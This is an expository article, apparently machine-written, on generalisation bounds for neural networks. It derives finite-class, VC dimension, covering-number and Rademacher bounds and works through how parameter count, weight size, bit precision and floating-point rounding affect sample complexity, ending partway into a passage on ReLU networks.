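# Generalisation bounds for neural networks from parameter count, weight size and bit precision

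## What a generalisation bound says, and how the size of a set of networks is measured

A generalisation bound is a guarantee that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Such bounds belong to statistical learning theory, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) traces to Russia in the 1960s. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the network reproduces a collection of examples. This does not ensure correct answers on other examples, because a network with enough weights can store the ones it was given. The usual way to get a guarantee is to measure the set of networks that training could have produced. If that set is small compared with the number of examples, a good score on the examples is unlikely to be due to chance.

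### Training error and expected error

Suppose a learner receives n training examples, each an input x with a correct label y that is either −1 or +1. The training error R̂(f) of a network f is the fraction of these examples that f gets wrong. The expected error R(f) is the probability that f gets a new example wrong. The generalisation gap is the expected error minus the training error. For tasks where mistakes vary in size, such as predicting a price, an average loss replaces the fraction or probability of mistakes. A network can have a small gap and still perform badly. For example, a classifier that flips a coin has a gap near zero but is wrong half the time.

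The theory assumes that all examples, old and new, come independently from one probability distribution, but it assumes nothing about what that distribution is. A guarantee can hold for every distribution, including those with rare and difficult inputs, because inputs that are unlikely to appear in training are equally unlikely to appear later. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the example of someone who learns to predict the quality of coffee but never buys the cheap kind. This person learns nothing about cheap coffee, but will seldom have to judge it later.

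Independence is a restrictive assumption. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of drug discovery, where chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) explains that the definitions carry over unchanged when each input is a whole graph, such as a molecule. But when the task is to label single nodes, it is less clear what counts as one independent draw. Some researchers draw a graph together with one of its nodes, while others fix a single graph and draw only nodes.

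A random sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so a guarantee needs both an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to guarantee a generalisation gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Why one network is easy and a trained network is not

Take a single network f and fix it before anyone draws the data. On each example f is either wrong or right, so its training error is the average of n independent ones and zeros whose mean is the expected error. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far such an average strays from its mean:

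P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 738 examples. The calculation does not depend on the architecture of f, so 738 examples are enough for a network with ten weights or ten billion. A held-out test set works in this way because the network is fixed before the test examples are used.

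Training breaks the condition because it chooses the network after seeing the data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example where zero training error doesn't mean low expected error. The input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label is +1 from 0.5 upwards and −1 below. A classifier stores the training examples, repeats their labels when they appear again, and outputs +1 for every other input. Its training error is zero, but its expected error is 1/2, the same as guessing, however large n is.

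Hoeffding's inequality remains true here, but it does not apply. For any one function, only a small share of possible samples is misleading. Each function has its own misleading samples, however, and a learner that picks the function to suit the sample can land on a misleading pair every time. The remedy is to demand a statement about the whole hypothesis class H, meaning the set of all functions that the learner could output. With probability at least 1 − δ,

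|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ ε for every f in H at once.

This bound is uniform, so it holds for whichever network in H training returns, regardless of how the learner chose it. It also implies that the network with the lowest training error has a true error at most 2ε above that of the best network in H, because the chosen network's true error may exceed its training error by up to ε, and the best network's training error may exceed its true error by up to ε.

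A uniform bound is pessimistic because it has to cover the worst function in the class, including functions that no sensible training procedure would reach, and critics have long objected to this. The approach also requires restricting H, because no uniform bound can hold for the class of all functions, which contains every memorising classifier.

### The networks, and a very small example

The networks in question are mostly feedforward networks with ReLU activation. Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, define them layer by layer. A network has L layers. Layer ℓ takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies them by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of further weights, called biases. It then passes each result through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), except in the last layer, which leaves its results as they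 are. The width N is the size of the largest layer. If layer ℓ produces N_ℓ numbers, the total number of parameters is

W = Σ N_ℓ (N_{ℓ−1} + 1), summed over the L layers.

A network with three inputs, hidden layers of four and six neurons, and one output has 16 + 30 + 7 = 53 parameters, including biases. The sign of the output gives the predicted class. The architecture consists of the wiring, the layer sizes and the activation functions, but not the values of the weights. The hypothesis class is the set of all networks with a given architecture and permitted weights.

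The smallest interesting network has no hidden layer. Its one neuron takes a number x, adds a bias −θ, and outputs +1 if x ≥ θ and −1 otherwise. This is a threshold function, like a rule that flags every patient whose temperature is at least θ. There are infinitely many threshold functions, because θ can be any real number, but the class is simple, and a useful measure of size should reflect that. The class is also learnable. As Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, a uniform guarantee for thresholds amounts to estimating a whole cumulative distribution function from one sample. The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem has justified this since 1933.

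### VC dimension

The most direct way to measure the size of a class is to count its functions, and when the count is finite, its logarithm appears in the bound. Counting fails even for threshold functions on the real line, because there are infinitely many of them. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the ways the functions in a class can label a finite set of points.

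Their argument starts by imagining a second, "ghost" sample of n examples. If a function's errors on two independent samples are close to each other, both are probably close to the expected error, so one can compare the two samples and forget about the unknown distribution. Only the 2n sampled points now matter, and two functions that label those points identically count as one. Write G(n) for the growth function, the largest number of different labellings that the class produces on any n points. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the resulting bound as

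P( some f in H has |R(f) − R̂(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2 G(2n) exp(−nε²/4).

A threshold function labels points sorted from left to right −1 up to some place and +1 after it, so threshold functions can label n points in n + 1 ways. This count appears in the proof on threshold classes in *Answer or Abstain* (2026). On 20 points there are 21 such labellings, out of more than a million conceivable ones. Putting G(2n) = 2n + 1 into the bound, with ε and δ at 0.05 as before, gives about 23,100 examples. This is about thirty times the figure for one fixed function, and much of the excess comes from loose constants, but the bound is finite and covers infinitely many functions.

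The VC dimension summarises the growth function in one number. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a function for every labelling of the set, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Threshold functions can give a single point either label, but they can never label the left of two points +1 and the right one −1, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals on the line, which label the inside +1 and the outside −1, have VC dimension 2. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the growth function of a class with VC dimension d is at most (en/d)^d once n ≥ d. This bound is polynomial in n, whereas the growth function of an unrestricted class is 2ⁿ.

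Later work sharpened the constants and removed a logarithm. In the form that Berner and colleagues state, there is a universal constant c such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ c √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The matching sample complexity is of order (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε², where d is the VC dimension. Alon and colleagues describe this as the optimal worst-case rate. For a class of two-valued functions, uniform convergence over every distribution holds exactly when d is finite. VC dimension need not follow the number of parameters. For example, the functions sign(sin(ax)) have a single parameter a, but their VC dimension is infinite because sin(ax) can oscillate fast enough to match any labelling of suitably chosen points (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

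### Covering number

Another approach is to approximate the class by a finite list of functions. The covering number M(ε) is the smallest number of functions that come within distance ε of every function in the class, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. The covering number depends on the choice of distance. For example, let the distance be the fraction of sampled points on which two functions disagree, and consider thresholds on 1,000 points with ε = 0.05. They produce 1,001 labellings, which can be ordered so that each differs from the next at one point. Each representative covers itself and up to 50 neighbours on either side, so ten representatives are enough. The number stays near 1/(2ε) however many points there are. This is consistent with a lemma of David Haussler, who proved that a class of VC dimension d has a covering number of at most (C/ε)^d for a universal constant C.

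Many results for neural networks use a stricter distance, the largest difference in output over all possible inputs. Thresholds then have no finite cover at all, since two different thresholds always disagree completely somewhere between them. A ramp behaves better. The small ReLU network

ReLU(s(x − θ)) − ReLU(s(x − θ) − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 with slope s, and moving θ by a distance t changes its output by at most st. If θ lies between 0 and 1, then s/(2ε) ramps, rounded up, cover the class. The slope s is a weight of the network, so larger weights need a longer list.

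Petersen and Zech turn covers of this kind into a bound. Let the outputs lie between −1 and 1, let the loss change by at most K times any change in the output, and let R and R̂ now stand for average losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ 4K √( (ln M(1/√n) + ln(2/δ)) / n ) + 2K/√n.

The proof applies a bound for finite classes to the representatives. The last term accounts for the error from replacing each function with its nearest representative, counted once on the training data and once on the true distribution.

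### Rademacher complexity

VC dimension ignores the data, which makes it safe and often loose. Rademacher complexity takes the distribution of the inputs into account. Toss a fair coin for each training input to give it a random label σᵢ of −1 or +1, and find the function in the class that agrees best with these labels. The score (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement at chance level. The Rademacher complexity 𝓡(H) is the average of the best score over coin tosses and samples. A class that fits pure noise has a complexity near 1, and its low training error is no evidence of anything. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the bound in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

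R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2𝓡(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For thresholds, finding the best match to random labels is the same as finding the peak of a random walk. If the inputs are all different, this makes 𝓡(H) about 1.6/√n, or 0.05 for 1,000 inputs. By the bound, roughly 7,800 examples are then enough to keep the expected error within 0.05 of the training error, a third of the number given by the growth-function calculation.

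The measures are closely linked. Berner and colleagues derive the VC theorem through Rademacher complexity, using Richard Dudley's inequality, which sums the square root of the metric entropy over all scales of approximation. Summing over scales affects the rate. A cruder argument gives a gap of order √(log(n+1)/n) for thresholds, and *II. High Dimensional Estimation under Weak Moment Assumptions* (2020) notes that the logarithm is unnecessary. Berner and colleagues also cite a lower bound showing that the expected worst gap in a class cannot be much smaller than the Rademacher complexity of its losses, apart from a term of order 1/√n. A bound that is loose at this stage is therefore loose because it must hold for the whole class, and a cleverer proof of the same uniform statement would not help much.

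### Margins and vacuous bounds

A network classifier computes a score for each class and reports the class with the highest one. This last step discards information, and Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, stress that turning real-valued outputs into labels is very sensitive to small changes in the function. The margin of an example, which keeps the lost information, is the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the highest other score, so it is negative when the classifier is wrong. For a threshold function, the natural counterpart is the distance from x to θ on the correct side.

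Requiring a large margin can make a class much smaller. For linear classifiers that separate data inside a ball of radius r and keep every point at least ρ from the decision boundary, von Luxburg and Schölkopf quote a bound on the VC dimension of 4r²/ρ² + 1, whatever the number of input coordinates. If r is ten times ρ, the bound is 401, even for inputs with a million coordinates. Classes of real-valued functions have an analogue of VC dimension, the fat-shattering dimension, which counts only labellings that the class achieves by at least a set margin.

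Any of these bounds can be true but vacuous, meaning that the limit it sets on the error rate is no better than guessing. Thresholds are among the simplest infinite classes, yet with n = 100 and δ = 0.05 the growth-function bound allows a gap of 0.60, while a coin flip is wrong only half the time. For large networks, small samples are not the only problem. Berner and colleagues describe experiments in which networks fitted randomly assigned labels with no training errors. A class that can do this has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, and any uniform bound over the whole class is vacuous at that sample size.

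### Number, size and precision of the weights

To get a useful figure for a neural network, one has to limit the class, which can be done through the number of weights, their size or their precision. The number of weights is W. Their size can be expressed as B, the largest magnitude of any single weight, or as a norm, a single number for the size of a whole weight vector or matrix. Their precision is the number of bits b that store each weight. Theorists often vary these separately. For instance, *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024) treats networks with bounded weights and networks with quantised weights, which can take only finitely many values, as different classes with their own covering numbers. In the threshold example, W is 1 because θ is the only free parameter. Limiting θ to the interval from −B to B still leaves infinitely many thresholds, while storing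 it in b bits leaves at most 2^b.

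## When a set of networks is finite, and the bound that follows

A network with W weights of b bits each has at most 2^(Wb) possible weight settings, so the networks with a given architecture and precision form a finite hypothesis class. For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound are enough to prove a generalisation guarantee that holds for every network in the class at once.

### The bound for a finite class

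Let |H| be the number of functions in the class. For any one function f, call a sample misleading if the training error of f differs from its expected error by ε or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of drawing such a sample is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events overlap. This rule is the union bound. Adding up over the class gives

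P( some f in H has |R(f) − R̂(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the sample complexity:

n = ( ln|H| + ln(2/δ) ) / (2ε²).

This guarantee holds for all networks in the class at once, so it covers whichever one training selects. As Zhao notes, the labels need not come from any network in the class.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the class size, because each new example shrinks the bound on the failure probability by a constant factor. At ε = 0.05, doubling the number of functions requires 139 more examples. One more bit of storage at most doubles the class, so it requires at most 139 more examples.

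The union bound is loose when the events overlap. Two networks that disagree only on one rare input have almost the same misleading samples, but the sum counts the probability of those samples twice. The growth function avoids some of this double counting.

### When the trained network makes no errors

Fewer examples are enough if the trained network fits the training data perfectly. Take a function whose expected error is greater than ε. The probability that it labels n independent examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). For ε = 0.05 and n = 100, this is about 0.6 per cent. By the union bound, the probability that any such function in the class survives all n examples is at most |H| exp(−εn), and setting this equal to δ gives

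n = ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

The number of examples needed now grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The general bound applies to error rates of any size, and an error rate measured on n examples fluctuates by about 1/√n. The sharper bound only has to rule out that a bad network made no mistakes by luck.

Zhao states the result for the case where some network in the class labels every input correctly. This guarantees that a network with zero training error exists, although training may fail to find it. The proof requires only that the trained network has zero training error, so the bound also holds when it is unknown whether a perfect network exists.

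### A worked example

A fixed architecture with W = 10,000 weights of b = 8 bits each gives a class whose size has a logarithm of at most 80,000 × ln 2, or about 55,452. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln(2/δ) adds 5.3, and dividing the sum by 2ε² = 0.005 gives about 11.1 million examples. If the trained network makes no training errors, the numerator is almost the same but the divisor is ε = 0.05, which gives about 1.1 million.

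| Bits per weight | Examples needed, any training error | Examples needed, no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 million | 139,000 |
| 8 | 11.1 million | 1.11 million |
| 32 | 44.4 million | 4.44 million |

The failure probability δ has little effect on the number of examples needed. Lowering it from one in a hundred to one in a million adds about 1,800 examples to the 11.1 million.

Solving for the gap instead of n gives

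|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ √( (Wb ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ),

which is about 0.59 √(Wb/n) when the network has many weights. The gap therefore shrinks like the square root of Wb/n. It stays above one half until there are about 1.4 examples for every bit of the network.

Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models*, prove a bound of this form for models with any bounded loss. They divide by n where Hoeffding's inequality allows 2n, so their version requires about twice as many examples. They also prove a bound that bridges the two columns of the table. For independent examples and error rates, it becomes

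R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( 2A R̂(f) / n ) + 4A/n, where A = Wb ln 2 + ln(1/δ).

The middle term vanishes as the training error approaches zero. In the 8-bit example with 11.1 million examples, A/n is 0.005. For a network with a training error of 1 per cent, this bound guarantees an expected error of at most 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent from the general bound. At a training error of 10 per cent, it is no better than the general bound.

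Metakalard and colleagues designed their bounds for time series, whose successive observations depend on each other. Their method keeps only observations far enough apart to be almost independent, and n is the number kept. They tested it on 200,000 observations from a simulated series in which each value is half the previous one plus random noise, using a model with one 32-bit weight. When they kept every 17th observation, the measured squared error was 0.99 and the bound guaranteed an error of at most 1.69. An older technique, which groups the observations into blocks, gave a bound of 4.36. Even the 1.69 bound is weak, because always predicting zero in this series gives a squared error of about 1.33.

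In a second test, the system switched at random between three linear rules, and the model had 12 weights of 32 bits each. Counting bits gave an upper bound of 10.4 on the generalisation gap, for a loss that cannot exceed 36. An earlier bound based on Rademacher complexity gave 27.8. So counting bits can give a tighter bound than a measure that depends on the data, at least when there are few weights.

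### Which weights give a finite class

The bound depends on the number of different functions, which can be smaller than the number of weight settings. For example, the classifier sign(wx) has infinitely many settings of its one real weight w, but it computes only three functions, one each for positive, negative and zero w. In most architectures, however, a class is finite only if each weight can take finitely many values or there are finitely many possible inputs.

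Bounded weights alone do not make a class finite. Thresholds limited to an interval are one example, and the network f(x) = wx with w between 0 and 1 is another. This network outputs w at x = 1, so every value of w gives a different function. The union bound then adds up infinitely many equal terms and gives no useful bound. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, support vector machines and quantum circuits, which all have continuous parameters. Bounding the weights does let us approximate the class with a finite list of networks, as a later section explains.

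Integer weights of unlimited size also generally give an infinite class. The functions f(x) = wx for w = 1, 2, 3 and so on are all different. The same is true of classifiers, because sign(w₁x − w₂) has its threshold at w₂/w₁, which can be any fraction. The functions in such a class can still be listed in a sequence, so a bound that divides δ unequally among them can cover the class, as a later section explains.

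If every weight is an integer between −B and B, each has 2B + 1 possible values, so the class is finite and has at most (2B + 1)^W functions. For B = 127 there are 255 values, which fit in 8 bits. Doubling B adds only about one bit per weight, so the size of the weights has a much weaker effect than their number. The same count applies to fixed-point weights, which are integers multiplied by a fixed step.

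The permitted values need not be evenly spaced. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws each weight from a codebook, which is any finite list of values. A weight that must be −1, 0 or 1 takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The codebook has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, or its own bits must be counted too. If a program picks the 256 values of an 8-bit codebook to suit the trained weights and stores each value in 32 bits, the codebook adds 8,192 bits to the count. For 10,000 weights, this increases the count by about a tenth.

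### Floating-point weights and rounded arithmetic

Most networks use floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a significand that holds the leading digits, and an exponent that sets the scale. A format with p bits for the significand and q for the exponent uses p + q + 1 bits. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has p = 7 and q = 8. A b-bit format has at most 2^b numbers, so the class is finite.

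A finite set of values requires a limit on both size and resolution. Some theoretical work uses an idealised format that limits the significand but lets the exponent be any integer. This format has infinitely many values even if their magnitude is bounded, because 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on all lie between 0 and 1.

Computers also round the result of each addition and multiplication, so a stored network computes a different function than the same weights would give in exact arithmetic. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of (1/t) × (1 + t − 1) for a very small t. The exact answer is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic with t = 2⁻²⁵, the computer rounds 1 + t to 1, subtracts 1 to get 0, and returns 0.

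The finite-class bound still holds for rounded networks because its proof doesn't depend on a network's internal structure. However, both the training error and the expected error must be those of the rounded network. If engineers train a network in 32 bits and then convert it to 8 bits, they have to measure the training error again on the 8-bit version before they can use the smaller count of possible networks.

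Rounded sums also depend on the order in which the computer adds the terms, and graphics processors often use an order that depends on the hardware, as Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*. The same weights can then compute several functions. The count of 2^(Wb) is valid for one fixed order and one fixed implementation of the activation function. If several versions are possible, the count has to include each one.

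Large networks can still be very flexible with rounding. In the same paper, Park and colleagues prove that floating-point networks with ReLU, sigmoid and many other activations can represent every function from a given set of floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs, if they have enough weights. Rounded cosine activations fail in several formats because the first layer maps some different inputs to the same values. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) extends this work to the gradients that software computes during training. The class is finite for each architecture but becomes very large as W grows.

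### When the architecture can vary

So far we have assumed that the architecture is fixed before training. If training can also choose the connections, the class must include every network it could produce. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, count these networks by describing each one as a list of its connections. For each non-zero weight, the list gives the b bits of its value and the indices of the two neurons it connects. A network with W weights has at most W neurons, so each index takes about log₂ W bits. The description has length of order Wb + W log W, so the class has at most 2^O(Wb + W log W) functions.

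The extra term can be larger than the original one. With 10,000 weights and as many as 10,000 neurons, a neuron number takes 14 bits. Each 8-bit weight then needs 36 bits, 8 for its value and 28 for the numbers of the two neurons it connects. The worked example therefore requires about 50 million examples instead of 11.1 million. With fewer neurons, each neuron number can take fewer bits, which makes the list shorter.

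Pruning, which removes connections after looking at the data, is a practical case. Suppose an engineer prunes an architecture of 100,000 weights to 10,000 non-zero weights of 8 bits. Counting every setting of the full architecture, with zero allowed as a value, gives 800,000 bits, while the list of connections gives at most about 360,000. Both counts are valid, so the engineer can use the smaller one.

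Choosing among a few architectures requires far fewer extra examples. If an engineer fixes 1,000 architectures in advance, each with at most 10,000 weights of 8 bits, and keeps whichever works best, the class is at most 1,000 times larger. This adds ln 1,000 to the numerator, which raises the number of examples needed by about 1,400 at ε = 0.05. If the number of weights is unlimited, the class is infinite again, even with one bit per weight.

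### Finitely many possible inputs

A class of classifiers is also finite if there are only k possible inputs. Each input gets one of two labels, so there are at most 2^k classifiers, even if the weights are unbounded real numbers. Kratsios, Neuman and Pammer (2024), in *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure*, start from the fact that every input to a digital computer comes from a finite grid. The finite-class bound then becomes

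|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ √( (k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

Each additional possible input doubles the number of functions in the class, so at ε = 0.05 it adds 139 to the number of examples the bound requires. A model whose input is the answers to ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible inputs, so the bound requires about 143,000 examples. That is enough to see every input many times on average, which makes a network almost unnecessary. Black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels have 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values, and the bound is useless for them. Adding one bit of precision to each of d input numbers makes the bound worse, because it multiplies the number of possible inputs, k, by 2^d. Graphs of bounded size with finitely many possible node features also form a finite input set, and a later section returns to them.

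Kratsios and colleagues propose bounds that use the distances between inputs as well as their number. They measure how far the sample is from the true distribution by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If a function's output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, its average error cannot differ much between two distributions with a small Wasserstein distance between them.

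The Wasserstein distance is estimated by representing the finite set of points in m dimensions. A small m gives a gap that shrinks like 1/√n, but it distorts the distances between points, and the constant in front grows with k. A large m gives a smaller constant but a slower rate of 1/n^(1/m). The learner can choose the m that gives the smallest bound for the available n.

For the class of all classifiers on k points, the geometric bound's advantage over the counting bound is doubtful. The version used in the comparison contains the term 8(k/n)^(1/d), where d is the number of input coordinates. For d = 3 this term is below 1 only if there are more than 512 examples per possible input, and with that many examples the counting bound already limits the gap to about 0.03. The geometric bound does grow more slowly with k, but only where both bounds are vacuous.

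The bound is more useful when the functions cannot change quickly. Suppose each function has three inputs and one output, all between 0 and 1, and a slope of at most L = 1, and the loss changes no faster than the output. With a million examples and δ = 0.01, the bound on the gap is about 0.19, however finely the computer stores the inputs. This guarantee applies to a trained network only if something limits its slope, such as a cap on its weights.

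### Why the count is an overestimate

Different weight settings often compute the same function, so 2^(Wb) is an upper limit on the number of functions. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, together with their weights, does not change the output. In a ReLU network, neither does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights, if the format can store the new values. Li and colleagues mention such symmetries as a reason a VC dimension bound for a specific architecture can be better than the general limit of Wb.

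These two symmetries reduce the bit count only slightly. A network with 98 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and one output has 10,001 parameters, or 80,008 bits at 8 bits each. There are 100! ways to reorder the hidden neurons, which is about 2⁵²⁵, so merging them removes only about 525 bits. Rescaling can merge at most 2⁸ settings per neuron, because the new value of one non-zero weight determines the scaling factor. That removes at most another 800 bits. Together, the two symmetries reduce the bit count by less than 2 per cent.

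Redundancy matters more because some functions can be computed by far more weight settings than others. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. In a network with 100 hidden neurons, a function that needs only five of them therefore has many more weight settings than one that needs all 100. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) use this in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* to explain why a large network can learn from few examples. They assume that a narrow "teacher" network produced the labels. The learner draws weight settings for a wider network at random, with all stored values equally likely, until one fits every training example.

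If a random setting matches the teacher with probability p, the learner needs about 1/p draws. It then chooses from roughly 1/p functions drawn without reference to the data, so −ln p replaces ln|H|. For the 98-100-1 network and a teacher with five hidden neurons, the formula counts only 596 weights instead of 10,001. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 this gives about 66,000 examples, compared with 1.1 million from the full count. The result applies to a typical network that fits the data, not to every one. Gradient descent does not draw networks at random, so applying the result to ordinary training also requires assuming that gradient descent finds similar networks.

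### Fewer bits or a better fit

Reducing the number of bits shrinks the class, but it can remove the networks that fit best. Li and colleagues split the excess error of a trained quantised network, compared with the best model in a larger reference class, into three parts. The representation error is the excess error of the best network with b-bit weights. The statistical error comes from having a finite sample, and the optimisation error comes from training that stops short of the lowest training error. More bits can reduce the representation error, but they increase the number of examples needed to keep the statistical error within ε. When the loss is at most 1, their theorem requires 2(Wb ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/ε² examples. This is four times the earlier number, because the gap has to be at most ε/2 for both the trained network and the best b-bit network.

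The best precision depends on the number of examples per weight. Suppose rounding the weights to b bits raises the training error by 2^(−b), while the gap is 0.59 √(Wb/n). With 1,000 examples per weight, the sum of the two is smallest at 8 bits, where it is about 0.06. With ten examples per weight, it is smallest at 4 bits, but the total is 0.43, which is little better than guessing. Real networks may lose accuracy faster or more slowly than 2^(−b), but the gap grows only like √b, so a few more bits are worth adding when they improve the fit a lot.

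A network with fewer bits per weight can also need more weights to represent the same function. Li and colleagues cite a calculation by Ding and co-authors that accounts for this and suggests one to four bits per weight for the cases it examined. The calculation compares bounds, so it does not prove that these precisions are the best.

Li and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that builds the optical computing hardware they used, trained a network with an average of 1.1 bits per weight. It reached 94.95 per cent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small clothing images. For the set's 60,000 training images, the finite-class bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 only for networks with up to about 425 one-bit weights. For larger networks, the evidence of good generalisation comes from the test images.

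*Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the expected gap without counting networks. It studies a common training method that ignores the rounding step when computing gradients, and considers how much the trained network changes when one training example is replaced. A small change implies a small expected gap, and for two-layer networks the bound is of order 1/√n. Unlike the finite-class bound, it applies only to this training method.

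*Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) analyses a trained mixture-of-experts model, which sends each part of its input to some of several subnetworks, called experts. The proof estimates how far rounding the weights can shift the activations before the model misclassifies a sequence. Experts that learned common tokens have larger activations and tolerate larger shifts, so their weights can be rounded more coarsely. The finite-class bound can also cover a network with mixed precisions if the total number of bits replaces Wb and the number of bits for each weight is fixed before training.

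## Bounds from the number of parameters when weights are real numbers

When the weights are real numbers, a union bound over the networks is not useful, but the growth function can still be small. We can bound it by fixing the sample and treating the weights as variables. The weight space then splits into finitely many regions, and all networks in a region label the sample identically. Bounding the number of regions therefore bounds the growth function, which in turn bounds the VC dimension.

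### One neuron

Suppose a neuron has a single input x and outputs the sign of wx + c. The settings (w, c) that give an example x the label +1 lie on one side of a line through the origin of the (w, c) plane. Three different examples give three lines, which cut the plane into six regions, so the neuron can produce six of the eight possible labellings. The other two give the middle example a different label from both outer examples. In general, n different examples give 2n regions and therefore 2n labellings.

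A neuron with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, and its VC dimension is also D + 1. The textbook proof in *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) appends a 1 to every input, making each example a vector with D + 1 coordinates. If D + 1 such vectors are linearly independent, the weights can be chosen to give them any outputs, so the neuron shatters them. Among D + 2 vectors, one must be a linear combination of the others. If the neuron gives the others labels that match the signs of their coefficients in this combination, its output on the remaining vector is positive, so it cannot label that example −1.

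### Threshold networks

*What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) extended the count to whole networks of threshold units, which output only +1 or −1. The U units can be ordered so that each takes its inputs from the data and from earlier units. On n examples, the first unit can produce at most G₁(n) labellings, where Gᵢ is the growth function of unit i. For each of these labellings, the second unit receives n fixed inputs and can label them in at most G₂(n) ways. The same argument applies to every later unit, so the growth function of the network is at most the product of the growth functions of its units.

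A unit with w weights has VC dimension w, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma its growth function is at most (en/w)^w. For a given total W, the product of these factors is largest when all units have equally many weights, which gives

G(n) ≤ (Uen/W)^W for n ≥ W.

If the network shatters n points, then G(n) = 2ⁿ. Since 2ⁿ is larger than the right-hand side once n reaches 2W log₂(eU), the VC dimension is below that number. Thomas Cover had proved a bound of the same order, W log W, in the 1960s.

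For the 98-100-1 network of the previous section, which has 10,001 parameters and 101 units, the upper bound on the VC dimension is about 162,000. Baum and Haussler also give a lower bound for networks with one hidden layer, which is 9,800 here. The VC dimension is therefore between about 1 and 16 times the number of parameters.

Their sample size for an expected error of at most ε is

n ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32U/ε),

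provided that the trained network misclassifies no more than a fraction ε/2 of the examples. For the 98-100-1 network and ε = 0.1, this is about 33 million examples. Baum and Haussler call the constant 32 undoubtedly an overestimate, and suggest that W/ε examples, here about 100,000, may be nearer the truth. That agrees with a rule of thumb that the engineer Bernard Widrow had proposed: ten examples per weight for 90 per cent accuracy. The theorem covers the worst distribution, while the rule describes what usually happens, so both can be right.

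If training also chooses which connections to keep, W counts only the connections and units that remain, and the number of original connections becomes another factor inside the logarithm. If the 98-100-1 network had been pruned from one with 100,000 connections, the requirement would roughly double, to 70 million.

### Whether the logarithm is necessary

The VC dimension of a single threshold unit equals its number of weights, and many researchers conjectured that a network's VC dimension could not exceed the sum of its units' VC dimensions. Maass (1994) disproved this in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*. For any r that is a power of two, he constructs a network with two hidden layers and at most 17r² connections that shatters a set of r² log₂ r inputs.

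Each input in the set encodes three positions: p and q, which run from 1 to r, and m, which runs from 1 to log₂ r. To be able to produce every possible labelling of the inputs, the network has to store log₂ r bits for every pair (p, q), but it has only a fixed number of weights per pair. Maass therefore makes each adjustable weight an integer between 1 and r, which holds log₂ r bits. Two threshold units compare each such weight with p. One outputs 1 if p is at least the weight and the other outputs 1 if p is at most the weight, so both output 1 only if p equals the weight.

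The number of shattered points grows like W log W, so Baum and Haussler's bound has the right order. Because its constants are large, however, the construction shatters more points than it has connections only once r reaches 2¹⁷, when the network has about 275 billion connections.

### ReLU networks, layer by layer

A ReLU unit passes on a number instead of a label, so the unit-by-unit count no longer works: the first unit can produce infinitely many different outputs on the same sample. The remedy is to follow how the output depends on the weights. Take a small network with output

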